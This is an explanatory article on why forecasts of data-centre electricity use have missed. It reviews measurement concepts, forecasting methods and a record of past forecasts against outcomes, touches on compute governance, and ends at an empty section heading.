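# Why forecasts of computing's electricity use keep missing, and what that means for compute governance

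## How is computing's electricity use measured and forecast?

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers (the computers that run websites, store files and train AI models) and the equipment that powers and cools them. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects that figure to roughly double by 2030. Analysts have made such forecasts since the late 1990s, mostly for utilities and governments that must decide what to build. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found projections for 2030 ranging from just over 200 terawatt-hours to nearly 8,000. More recently, people who want to regulate AI have become interested in this electricity use, because training a large model requires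 a great deal of electricity.

Part of the disagreement is really about the future. Another part arises because people use the same words for different quantities.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment. Engineers measure it in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is power added up over time, so a machine that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Studies of national consumption usually report TWh. Developers and utilities use MW and GW because wires and transformers must be able to carry the highest draw, whatever the yearly total.

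A single site has several different figures in megawatts. Start with one server. Its rated power is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet, generally the sum of the maximums for all its components, and it draws less than that most of the time. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculate the average draw like this:

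average power = (operating power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Utilisation here means a server's average workload over the year as a share of its maximum. For example, a hypothetical AI server with a rated power of 10 kW might draw 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. It would average 6.8 kW at 80% utilisation and 3.2 kW, less than half as much, at 20%. Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilisation for training (producing a model) and, by 2030, 20% for inference (running a finished model to answer requests). They took the inference figure from industry experts and have little measured data to check it against.

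Cooling and power conversion add to the electricity that servers use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a server that averages 3.2 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.5 accounts for 4.8 kW at the meter. Smith and colleagues estimate a US average of 1.45 in 2024, and about 1.145 for facilities that serve AI equipment. A low PUE does not prove that a site computes efficiently. Mytton points out in *How much energy do data centers use?* that the ratio falls when the computing load rises, even if nothing has become more efficient. The electricity an idle server draws also counts as computing use.

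Then there is interconnection capacity, the maximum power a site has asked or contracted to draw from the grid. Developers ask for more than they expect to use, because they want spare equipment for breakdowns and maintenance and a margin on top. Analysts link capacity to actual use through the load factor, which is average power divided by some stated capacity. Smith and colleagues' central estimate for US data centres in 2030, 649 TWh, shows how the conversion works:

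- 649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = an average draw of 74 GW
- 74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of interconnection capacity

The 0.5 in the second line is a load factor of 50%, measured against interconnection capacity. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a consultancy study that a data-centre developer paid for, gives a higher load factor of 80–90% because it divides by the site's own peak draw. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) gives figures that connect the two measures. In its meter data, data centres average about 85–90% of their yearly peak. It also reports that, in the experience of one Californian utility with many such customers, the peak reaches at most 67% of the capacity the customer requested. Multiplying the two gives an average draw of at most 57–60% of requested capacity. So 50% is a reasonable figure for a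 typical site, though Smith and colleagues admit that it lacks good documentation.

The result depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing 74 GW by 0.85 gives 87 GW, which is a fair guess at the sum of the sites' peaks but is 61 GW below the interconnection capacity. Neither number is enough to work out how many power stations a country must build, because sites may not peak when the rest of the grid does, and some will generate their own electricity.

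### Energy as demand divided by efficiency

Forecasters have to get two things right, and Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to Ohio manufacturers, sets them out as an identity:

electricity use per year = computations per year ÷ computations per kWh

The numerator is service demand, the amount of computing people want done. The denominator is energy efficiency. The identity holds by definition, so nobody disputes it. The difficulty is that both terms have tended to grow fast, and electricity use is whatever remains after they have mostly cancelled. Suppose that a group of data centres uses 100 TWh today:

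| Yearly growth in service demand | Yearly growth in efficiency | Electricity use after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 150 TWh |
| 25% | 25% | 100 TWh |
| 30% | 20% | 223 TWh |
| 20% | 25% | 66 TWh |

In the top row, service demand grows 9.3-fold over the decade and efficiency 6.2-fold. If a forecaster expected that row and the one below it occurred, an error of five percentage points in a single growth rate would put the final total off by half. Even a one-point error in annual efficiency growth, 21% instead of 20%, changes the total by 8%.

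Errors larger than that are easy to make. According to Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a report with funding from the chipmaker Nvidia, the efficiency of computers at peak output doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and about every 2.6 years afterwards. Those doubling times correspond to roughly 54% and 31% a year, or a 76-fold and a 14-fold gain per decade. Anyone who carried the old rate forward from 2000 would have overstated efficiency in 2010 about fivefold, and would have understated electricity use by the same factor even with a perfect forecast of demand. (Servers seldom run at peak output, so these rates are only a rough guide to efficiency in practice.)

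The two terms also affect each other, because more efficient computing is cheaper and so attracts more use. Koomey and colleagues reject the argument, made by some writers and known as the Jevons paradox, that efficiency gains always raise consumption. They argue that energy is only one of the costs of computing and that new machines often displace old ones. But they concede that AI developers have so far put their efficiency gains into bigger and better models, and that electricity use rose as a result.

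### Three ways to forecast

Every forecast needs a starting value, and the best ones come from meters. Ireland's statistics office adds up the metered consumption of the country's data centres. Most governments don't collect this data, as Kamiya and Coroamă note, so the starting value is usually an estimate. Metered totals also give little information about what happens inside the buildings, which limits their use in forecasting.

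The quickest method is extrapolation. The forecaster extends a past growth rate from a starting value, or projects something that seems to move with electricity use, such as internet traffic. This requires very little data, and the arithmetic is easy to follow, but it assumes that the chosen rate or ratio will persist, and the method can't test that assumption. *Sources of data center energy estimates*, Mytton and Ashtine's review of 258 estimates from 46 publications, describes a typical case from 2013, in which two researchers took a value for 2012 and applied growth of 7.5%, 14% or 20% a year up to 2017. By 2017, the highest projection was more than 70% above the lowest. The researchers named the trends behind their three rates but did not publish the calculations. Across the literature, Mytton and Ashtine found that extrapolations start from much the same values as other methods and then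 diverge quickly. Kamiya and Coroamă generally rate studies of this type as low in quality, particularly when they project more than two or three years ahead.

A bottom-up model counts equipment instead. The modeller starts with shipments of servers and chips and assumes how long each machine stays in service to estimate how many are switched on in a given year. The modeller then multiplies that number by the average draw per machine, adds the draw of storage and network devices, and multiplies the sum by the PUE to get the total. A million of the invented servers above, busy 20% of the time in buildings with a PUE of 1.15, would use about 32 TWh a year. If they drew 3 kW when idle instead of 2 kW, they would use 40 TWh. The method's great advantage is that an analyst can see which assumption drives the result and check it.

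Bottom-up models need data that hardly anyone outside the industry has. Of the 46 publications in Mytton and Ashtine's review, 43% relied on a single market-research firm, IDC, most often for counts of equipment sold or installed, and outsiders often cannot inspect such figures. Forecasts also require extrapolation. Customers order chips between six months and two years in advance, and Smith and colleagues warn that shipment forecasts are especially uncertain past that point, so a bottom-up model for a distant year contains a fair amount of it. Kamiya and Coroamă advise modellers not to project more than five years ahead.

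Utilities and grid planners have a source of their own, the list of projects that have asked for a connection. In December 2025 Californian and neighbouring utilities reported requests from data centres for 23,278 MW, in a state where existing ones peaked at about 1,000 MW. Adding up the requests would give an absurd forecast. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, and many projects never go ahead. The California Energy Commission therefore cuts the total down in steps. Take the 9,587 MW of active applications that do not yet have a signed agreement:

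- 9,587 MW × 67% = 6,423 MW, the peak draw if developers built everything
- 6,423 MW × 33% = 2,120 MW, after allowing for projects that fall through

The commission assumes that projects with signed agreements have a 70% chance of going ahead and that inquiries have none, except in one utility's territory, where new applicants quickly replace those who drop out. It then spreads the growth over several years and forecasts 4,855 MW of new peak demand by 2040, about a fifth of what developers asked for.

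That calculation depends on assumptions about whether each project will go ahead, when it will connect, how much of its requested capacity it will use, how fast it will grow into that amount, and how its draw will vary over time. *Large Load Literature Review* (Srinivasan and Frick, 2025) reports that a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group recommends that forecasters state these assumptions openly. In California, the assumptions come largely from utilities' experience and staff judgement. The commission's forecast flattens after the mid-2030s because it includes only the requests that utilities already know about, and few developers have yet asked for power that far ahead.

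The commission publishes a second total from the same requests, 7,381 MW by 2040, which assumes that every signed project goes ahead, along with half of the applications and a tenth of the inquiries. Planners use this version to size local lines, where building too little is more dangerous than building too much. It is a scenario, meaning a calculation of what would happen if certain assumptions held, whereas a forecast is what its author expects to happen. The IEA publishes a central projection along with sensitivity cases that vary assumptions such as how fast AI is adopted and how fast efficiency improves. Koomey argues for a wide spread of scenarios, including some in which AI's electricity use eventually falls, because he thinks nobody knows how either half of the identity will develop.

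A forecast can fairly be judged against the outcome, but a high scenario has failed only if its assumptions came true and its result did not. Newspapers and lobbyists still quote the highest scenario as though it were a prediction, and Kamiya and Coroamă specifically ask journalists to stop doing so.

### What counts as computing

Two careful studies can disagree because they count different machines. All computing and network equipment used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, and data centres alone used about 1.5%, according to Koomey's *New report out today* (2026). The rest includes data networks and people's computers and phones. For 2022, Mytton quotes IEA estimates of 240–340 TWh for data centres, 260–360 TWh for networks and 100–150 TWh for cryptocurrency, whose miners run specialised computers around the clock to earn new coins. An article about the electricity use of "the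 internet" could defensibly use the data-centre figure alone or add the network figure to it.

Cryptocurrency mining is the hardest to classify, because a mine looks much like a data centre from outside and some analysts count it as one. Smith and colleagues, Kamiya and Coroamă, and the IEA all leave it out. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* plots both the IEA's figure for 2025, which is 485 TWh without mining, and one from the Energy Institute and S&P Global, which is 788 TWh with it. Mining probably does not explain the whole gap of 303 TWh, which is at least twice the IEA's estimate for mining in 2022, so subtracting one figure from the other would give a poor estimate of cryptocurrency's share.

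Older studies differ in smaller ways over which equipment they count as part of a data centre. Mytton and Ashtine list two studies from 2007 that omit storage and network equipment, and an influential one from 2015 that counts the networks inside data centres under telecommunications.

### Why regulators of AI might look at electricity

Compute governance means rules and monitoring that act on AI through the chips and data centres it needs. To train a large model, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that was cheap for its time, used 2,048 Nvidia chips for just under two months in the main stage of its training, by the developer's figures. The largest runs need far more. Srinivasan and Frick cite an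 August 2025 paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that these runs draw about 100–150 MW each and projected 1–2 GW by 2028. A regulator who wants to apply rules above some amount of training would ideally count the floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic, but the developer keeps those records on its own computers. Electricity is easier for an outsider to observe, because a load of 100 MW needs either a large grid connection, which a utility will normally meter, or a power plant on the site. To estimate the amount of training from the electricity used, the regulator has to multiply energy by efficiency, which requires knowing which chips used the electricity, how efficiently they used it and how much went to anything other than training.

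## What did past forecasts predict, and what happened?

Most of the well-known forecasts of computing's electricity use were for years that have now passed, so they can be compared with what happened. The comparison needs some care because forecasters counted different equipment and the outcomes are also estimates. Many of those estimates come from a small group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory in California, and the same people made several of the forecasts.

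In one of its earliest forecasts, made in 1995, the group projected how much electricity office equipment in US commercial buildings would use in 2000. According to Berkeley Lab's *Information Technology and Resource Use*, an archive of the lab's work on the subject, actual use came within 15% of the projection. The gap arose because more people than expected left their computers and printers on at night.

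### The claim that the internet used 8% of US electricity

The most famous claim appeared in *Forbes* on 31 May 1999, under the headline "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". Peter Huber, a columnist at the magazine, and Mark Mills, a technology analyst, argued that digital technology would revive demand for electricity and therefore for coal. They drew on a longer report that Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, a group tied to the coal industry. Mills and Lovins (1999), in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, reprinted the article with the emails that followed it. (Lovins, a prominent advocate of energy efficiency, was one of its first critics.) Huber and Mills made three claims:

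- The internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of US electricity.
- All computers and chips together, including those not connected to a network, used about 13%.
- Half of the electric grid would be powering the digital economy "within the next decade".

The figures of 8% and 13% described electricity use at the time, so researchers could test them immediately. Some of the arithmetic was obviously odd. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and that its user spent 12 hours a week online. They concluded that this came to about 1,000 kWh a year, but it comes to 624 kWh.

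In December 1999 Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, a memo to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), went through the calculation in Mills's longer report, which arrived at 295 TWh. The largest item, 72 TWh, was for the computers behind major internet companies' websites. Mills had assumed that each one drew 250 kW, half of it for cooling. Berkeley Lab's own new supercomputer, which had about 600 processors and was among the most powerful in the world, drew 150 kW before cooling. The researchers started instead from a large IBM machine of the kind companies were then installing:

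- 6.4 kW rated power × ½ = 3.2 kW in actual use
- 3.2 kW × 4 = 12.8 kW, after allowing for peripheral equipment
- 12.8 kW × 1.5 = 19.2 kW, after allowing for cooling

That change alone cut 72 TWh to 5.5 TWh. For smaller web servers, Mills had counted each website as a server, although one server can host dozens of sites. Assuming five sites per server and a lower power draw for each machine reduced 52 TWh to 2.1 TWh. The estimate for telephone exchanges fell from 43 TWh to 4.8 TWh. For PCs, the researchers cited measurements of about 40 watts for a recent model and 90 watts for its monitor, but allowed 200 watts to be generous. They also cut the time online from 12 hours a week to seven, which brought the estimate for home and office PCs down from 75 TWh to about 12 TWh. Together, all the corrections cut Mills's total by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity.

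Some of the replacement numbers were guesses. Nobody knew how many sites a typical server hosted, and the seven-hour figure was the midpoint between surveys that gave two and twelve hours. But no plausible change to these guesses would account for an eightfold difference.

Mills defended his PC figure by arguing that running 1,000 watts for 12 hours uses about as much energy as running 200–300 watts for 50 hours, and that many people left their machines on that long. Koomey and colleagues answered that people also use computers to write letters and do their accounts, so those extra hours did not count as internet use. They thought Mills had asked the wrong question, because any division of a PC's electricity between the internet and everything else is arbitrary.

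The lab's next study, Berkeley Lab (2001), therefore covered all US office and network equipment, and estimated that it used 74 TWh in 1999, or about 2% of the country's electricity. Adding telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers raised the share to about 3%, compared with the 13% in *Forbes*. The consultancy Arthur D. Little also estimated about 3% in 2002. Mills had pointed Lovins to a government survey that put computers in commercial buildings at 4% of national supply in 1995, and argued that the number of machines had exploded since. The later estimates of about 3% did little to support his argument. Joseph Romm, a former Department of Energy official, reasoned that if Mills were right, the US economy must have needed more electricity per dollar of output after the internet arrived. Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*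 reports that it needed less.

Huber and Mills's forecast that computing would use half of US electricity was less accurate than the estimates it started from. By 2010 US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. Adding the 3% that all computing equipment used in 1999 gives 5%, a tenth of the forecast, and this sum counts some servers twice. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, had already called the forecast completely implausible in 2002, and none of their scenarios for office and communications equipment reached 5% by 2020.

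By then the claim had spread widely. During California's power shortages of 2000 and 2001, many people blamed computers, although demand in the state had grown only modestly over the previous ten years. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that senior officials believed the forecast and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. The overbuilding had other causes too, including the opening of US electricity markets to competition, and it is hard to say how much the forecast in *Forbes* contributed.

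### The 2007 report to Congress

Congress then asked the EPA to study data centres. *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that they had used 61 TWh in 2006, which was 1.5% of US electricity and more than twice as much as in 2000. If current trends continued, consumption would reach almost 100 TWh within five years. If the best available practices were adopted everywhere, it could be up to 55% lower.

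These figures include server rooms and closets in ordinary office buildings, which makes a large difference. A Berkeley thesis on data centres put them at no more than 0.12% of US electricity use at the end of 2000, while Brown and colleagues' figures imply about 0.8% for the same year.

Four years later, *The New York Times* asked for an update. *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010* (Koomey, 2011) used newer counts of installed servers from the market-research firm IDC to estimate that US consumption had grown by 20% to 53% over the five years, with a midpoint of 36%. The 2007 forecast had implied growth of 93%, so its projected consumption for 2010 was about 1.4 times the midpoint estimate (1.93 ÷ 1.36). Industry executives accepted the result but warned that the slowdown might be temporary, according to Eco-Business' *Data centers' power use less than was expected*. Growth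 did pick up again, though it took most of the decade.

### Mills's second forecast

Mills returned to the subject in *The Cloud Begins with Coal* (Mills, 2013), which the National Mining Association and a coal-power lobby sponsored. This time he estimated that everything digital worldwide used about 1,500 TWh, which he described as approaching 10% of the world's electricity. The world generated roughly 23,000 TWh that year, so the share was closer to 6.5%. His total is hard to judge for accuracy because it includes at least 560 TWh for manufacturing the equipment and a share of the world's televisions, which other counts often leave out.

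He was more specific about data centres, writing that their electricity use would approach 1,000 TWh within a decade if a Microsoft projection was roughly accurate. Lovins gives their average draw in 2023 as about 41 GW, or 359 TWh over the year, so this forecast was too high by a factor of 2.8.

Demand has grown quickly since then, so anyone who assumed that data centres' electricity use would stay flat for good was wrong. Mills believes events have proved him right. In *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025), given to a US House committee, he called 2024 the year in which growth in US electricity demand returned to normal after two decades with none. He also repeated his old argument that demand for computing has always grown faster than efficiency. He has a point that electricity growth has picked up. Total US consumption rose by only 0.3% a year between 2005 and 2023, then by 2.1% in 2024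 and 2.4% in 2025, according to Koomey's 2026 talk.

But his numbers have not proved right. Data centres now account for 4.7% of US electricity. Half of the grid, even at its 1999 size, would be about 1,800 TWh, while Smith and colleagues' central estimate for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh. He expected 1,000 TWh worldwide by about 2023, which is close to what the IEA now projects for 2030. In the essay he submitted with his testimony, he attributed well over 90% of the forecast rise in demand to conventional computing rather than AI. The IEA reports that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If these sites made up only 8% of data centre consumption at the start of the year, which is Lovins's figure for AI's share in 2023, they would still have accounted for about a quarter of that year's growth.

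A prediction of growth with no date attached will probably come true eventually. Mills attached dates, and on those he was wrong both times.

### The flat forecast and the boom

In 2016, by contrast, a Berkeley Lab team led by Arman Shehabi projected almost no growth. The team estimated that US data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. This looked sensible because consumption had hardly changed since 2010. Masanet and colleagues later found that worldwide consumption had been similarly flat up to 2018. Shehabi's team also revised growth between 2005 and 2010 down to 24%, which would make the 2007 report's projection too high by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.4.

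The forecast was roughly right for about two years. The lab's next major study, published in 2024, put US use at 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. A constant annual growth rate between those years would mean about 106 TWh in 2020, the forecast's target year, so the forecast was about 30% too low. A planner who extended the flat forecast to 2023 would have expected less than half of the actual demand.

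The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh worldwide in 2026, with a central figure just above 800. The agency estimated that mining had used about 110 TWh in 2022 and would use about 160 TWh in 2026, which leaves roughly 640 TWh for data centres in the central case. But in the executive summary, it wrote that data centres could consume more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, without mentioning that this figure, from the top of the range, included cryptocurrency mining.

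Any comparison is provisional because 2026 is not quite over. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. If their use has grown at the 14% a year that the IEA now projects to 2030, it will reach about 555 TWh this year. Adding the 160 TWh expected for mining gives 715 TWh, which is inside the forecast range and about a tenth below the central figure of 800 TWh. By the Energy Institute and S&P Global's count, which also includes mining, the total had already reached 788 TWh in 2025, so the central figure may turn out slightly low. The central figure is 44% higher than the 555 TWh estimate mostly because that estimate leaves out mining.

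The IEA also got the growth rate right in a period of very fast change. It estimates that data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. This was a fairly easy test, though, because a forecast of no growth would have been only about 15% too low. Growth of 17% to 485 TWh implies consumption of about 415 TWh in 2024. The agency is also comparing its projection with its own estimate.

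### The record in one table

The ratio in the last column is the forecast divided by the outcome. A value above 1 means that the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster and year | Claim | Scope | Horizon | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 1995 | Projection for 2000 | US commercial office equipment | 5 years | Up to 15% higher | About 0.9 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | 8% of US electricity | Internet, including manufacture of equipment | Present | About 1% | 8 |
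| Huber and Mills, 1999 | 13% of US electricity | All computers and chips, including manufacture | Present | About 3% | 4 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Half of the US grid | The digital economy | 10 years | At most about 5% | 10 or more |
| EPA report, 2007 | Growth of about 93%, 2005–2010, on current trends | US data centres and server rooms | 3 years | Growth of 36% (range 20–53%) | 1.4 (1.3–1.6) |
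| Mills, 2013 | Nearly 1,000 TWh | World data centres | 10 years | About 360 TWh | 2.8 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | 73 TWh | US data centres | 4 years | About 106 TWh, interpolated | 0.7 |
| IEA, January 2024 | 620–1,050 TWh, central figure about 800 | World data centres and cryptocurrency | 2 years | About 715 TWh, provisional | 1.1 |
| IEA, 2025 | Growth of about 17% | World data centres without cryptocurrency | 1 year | 17% | 1.0 |

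### Are forecasts biased upwards?

Six of the nine forecasts in the table were too high, some by a very wide margin. Koomey told his audience in Ohio that people have a well-documented tendency to exaggerate computing's electricity use. One of his examples is the claim, widely repeated around 2000, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling every year. Another is Mills's claim that a wireless Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser, needed as much electricity as a refrigerator once the network behind it was included. That estimate was about 2,000 times too high. Koomey asked Mills for the calculation nine times and got no reply.

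A list of exaggerations can't show how forecasts err on average, because it leaves out the forecasts that were right or too low. The table has a similar weakness, since Mills wrote or co-wrote four of its six overestimates, three of them in a single article. Without his forecasts, five rows remain, with ratios of 0.9, 1.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.0. Their geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving the true figure as equal and opposite errors, is 1.0. Five forecasts from two institutions prove very little, but they give no sign that researchers who count equipment carefully tend to overestimate.

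Repetition makes the famous errors seem more numerous than they were. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, traced the 8% figure and found only one source, Huber and Mills. Hundreds of articles may have repeated that one mistake. Corrections are also slow. Berkeley Lab's memo came out six months after the *Forbes* article, and its full study did not appear until February 2001.

Defenders of a bad forecast can also cite other forecasts as if they were outcomes. MasterResource's *Mark Mills* (2009), a post on a free-market energy blog, declared that the IEA had confirmed Mills's thesis. The IEA had only projected that computers and consumer electronics would use twice as much energy by 2022 and three times as much by 2030. Nobody could know in 2009 whether the projection was right, and it covered televisions and hi-fis as well as computers.

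The wider literature has outliers in both directions. Among the 2030 projections that Kamiya and Coroamă collected, the highest, from a 2015 scenario by Andrae and Edler, is about eight times what the IEA now expects. The lowest, just over 200 TWh, is between a fifth and a quarter of the IEA's figure, and less than half of what data centres already use. Hardly anyone writes about the low projection, because high ones make more interesting headlines and serve anyone who sells electricity or fuel.

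The more careful forecasts tended to project recent trends forward. Brown and colleagues had just seen consumption double in six years, and their reference case had it nearly doubling again. Shehabi's team had just seen several flat years and projected several more. Both missed the change in trend that followed. This evidence suggests that forecasts made during a boom are more likely to be too high, and those made during a lull too low. There is also reason to expect upward bias when the forecaster gains from a high number, as utilities may when they forecast their own sales. The coal industry's sponsorship of Mills fits that pattern too.

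### Can a warning defeat itself?

Huber and Mills' estimate of how much electricity the internet was already using was wrong by a factor of eight. A forecast may turn out wrong because it prompted people to prevent the problem it predicted, but that can't explain an error about past consumption.

The 2007 report may have helped prevent the growth it projected. Congress had requested it because it wanted to find savings. Brown and colleagues expected data centres to use almost 100 TWh if current trends continued, and they recommended ways to prevent that. The report led the EPA to extend Energy Star, its label for efficient products, to data centres and their equipment, according to Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Recession's silver lining*. The estimated range for consumption in 2010 overlaps the report's "improved operations" scenario.

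Koomey, who had worked on the report, considered that overlap a coincidence. In his figures, updating IDC's server count, with a small allowance for better cooling, lowers US growth from 93% to 53%. The remaining drop to the midpoint of 36% reflects slower growth in electricity use per server and some further improvement in cooling. About two-thirds of the shortfall was therefore due to companies running fewer servers than IDC had expected. One reason was the 2008 financial crisis, which had nothing to do with the EPA.

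The other main reason was virtualisation, software that lets one physical machine do the work of several. This means efficiency also helped hold down the number of servers. But growth in that number had already begun to slow by early 2007, months before the report came out in August. The EPA had been meeting with the industry about efficiency since January 2006, which may have had some influence, and companies also had their electricity bills to consider. The Energy Star label did not cover servers until 2009 or data-centre buildings until 2010, too late to explain much of what happened by 2010.

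So the warning probably accounts for little of the forecast's error in the first three years. It may account for more of it after 2010, when consumption stayed almost flat, but operators would have bought much of the efficient equipment without prompting from Congress because it was cheaper to run.

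## Why did electricity use stay nearly flat for a decade, and why did that end?

Between 2010 and 2018 the world's data centres took on several times as much work and used hardly any more electricity. The best-known evidence comes from Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, a bottom-up study published in *Science* that used new data on data centres' equipment and the kinds of building that housed it. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the study's authors, gives these changes over the eight years:

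- Electricity use rose from 194 to 205 TWh, or about 6%.
- The number of compute instances rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.
- Storage capacity rose 26-fold, and data centres' internet traffic 11-fold.
- The number of physical servers rose by 30%.

A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer and can share a server with others. If each instance had needed as much electricity in 2018 as in 2010, total electricity use would have reached 1,261 TWh. Instead, electricity use per instance fell by about 84%, or 20% a year.

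Instances are a rough measure of work, because an idle one counts as much as a busy one. The flat total is also an estimate, and not all other estimates agree with it. Mytton, in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, considers only two research groups' global models credible, and the second group, Hintemann and Hinterholzer, put consumption at 350–500 TWh in 2021. Reaching that range from 205 TWh in 2018 would have required growth of at least 70% in three years, so the two groups probably disagree about the level as well as the trend. This disagreement hardly affects the main finding, because the amount of work grew so much. Even if data centres had used 300 TWh in 2018, their electricity use per instance would have fallen by about three-quarters.

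### Where the savings came from

The change in electricity use can be split into the number of instances, the number of servers per instance, and the electricity per server (including its share of storage, networks and cooling):

6.5 × 0.2 × 0.813 = 1.06

Electricity use stayed nearly flat mainly because each compute instance needed fewer servers. By 2018, an instance needed only a fifth as many as in 2010. Electricity per server also fell, because average PUE (a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment) dropped by 25%. Without that drop, electricity per server would have risen by about 8%.

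Faster processors and virtualisation both reduced the number of servers per instance, and the published figures do not separate their effects. Koomey also reports that the energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four. Multiplying this by the fivefold drop in servers per instance would count some progress twice, since faster processors improve both figures.

Chipmakers improved processors mainly by shrinking transistors, so that each operation took less energy. They used the gain to fit more computing into the same power budget. In *Data center growth in the United States*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2018) put the maximum draw of a typical two-processor server at 365 W throughout the decade. They estimate that between 2010 and 2017 the number of fully used processors in US data centres nearly doubled while the amount of computing rose about tenfold, which means each fully used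 processor was doing roughly five times as much.

Most processors weren't busy, though. In 2010 the average US server ran at 14% of its capacity, and a two-processor machine drew 216 W even when it was doing nothing. Virtualisation reduced this waste. Suppose two servers each run at 10% utilisation, and that combining them adds five percentage points of overhead:

- 2 × (216 + 0.10 × (365 − 216)) = 462 W before
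- 1 × (216 + 0.25 × (365 − 216)) = 253 W after

This saves 45% of the electricity without any improvement in the hardware. Manufacturers also reduced the power servers draw when idle, which matters a lot for servers that are idle most of the time. Shehabi and colleagues expected a server's idle power to fall to 149 W by 2020 and average utilisation to double to 28%. At that utilisation, the lower idle power cuts a server's average draw by about a fifth.

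Storage improved even faster. The average hard drive held 0.9 terabytes and drew 11.3 W in 2010, and was expected to hold 10 terabytes and draw 6.5 W in 2020. The total capacity of hard drives in US data centres was expected to grow 21-fold over the same period. By these figures, their total power draw would have risen by 7%, from 404 MW to 432 MW.

Computing also moved from small server rooms to the largest sites, called hyperscale data centres. In 2010, a spare room that a company used for its servers typically had a PUE of 2.6, compared with 1.25 for a hyperscale data centre. Large sites can often use outside air for cooling, and their operators can schedule work to keep servers busier. In *How much energy do data centers really use?*, Masanet and Lei (2020) rank this move alongside better equipment and virtualisation as a main reason for the plateau.

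Shehabi's team also estimated that US data centres would have used nearly 170 TWh in 2020 if operators had kept their 2010 practices, compared with the 72 TWh the team expected. Both estimates include the same increase in computing speed, so the difference does not reflect progress in processors. Lower PUE accounts for between a fifth and just over a third of the difference, depending on whether one applies it before or after the other changes. Most of the rest comes from fuller servers and lower idle power.

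### Gains that could happen only once

Many of these improvements removed waste, and there was only so much waste to remove. A PUE of 1 means that all of a site's electricity reaches the computing equipment, so it can't go lower. A server can't be more than fully used. The effect is easiest to see in the power a site needs for the amount of work that one fully used two-processor server can do, calculated here from Shehabi's figures:

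| Site | Utilisation | Idle power | PUE | Power for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company server room, 2010 | 10% | 216 W | 2.60 | 6,000 W |
| Hyperscale data centre, 2020 | 50% | 149 W | 1.13 | 580 W |
| Theoretical limit | 100% | Irrelevant | 1.00 | 365 W |

Moving from the server room to the hyperscale site cuts the power by a factor of ten, even without a faster processor. After that, the power can fall by at most another factor of 1.6. In practice the further reduction is smaller, because demand varies through the day and operators need spare capacity.

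Most of the move to large data centres has already happened. According to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), hyperscale sites and colocation sites (large buildings that rent space to other companies) held 20% of US servers in 2014 and 74% in 2023. Over the same years, idle power in conventional servers fell from 51% to 36% of maximum power, but the most efficient machines stayed at 20–25%, which may be a practical floor. The researchers' model shows average PUE falling from 1.6 to 1.4, while Mytton gives a less favourable average of 1.58 in 2023 and notes that it had been flat for several years. The modelled figure may be too optimistic, since the researchers assume that cooling systems run as designed but admit that they rarely do. If so, ordinary buildings have more room to improve, but the best sites have little, as some have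 already reached 1.08.

Processor efficiency, by contrast, has no nearby limit as simple as the minimum PUE of 1. It can keep improving, though more slowly than it did before 2000.

The researchers who documented the flat period expected it to end. In 2018, Shehabi's team warned that it might be temporary, because efficiency would improve more slowly as more servers moved into the most efficient data centers. In 2020, Masanet's team estimated that known efficiency measures could offset the added electricity use from one more doubling in compute instances, which would take about three years at the pace of the previous eight. Masanet told Data Center Dynamics that the industry had to do more to avoid "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

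### What changed after 2017

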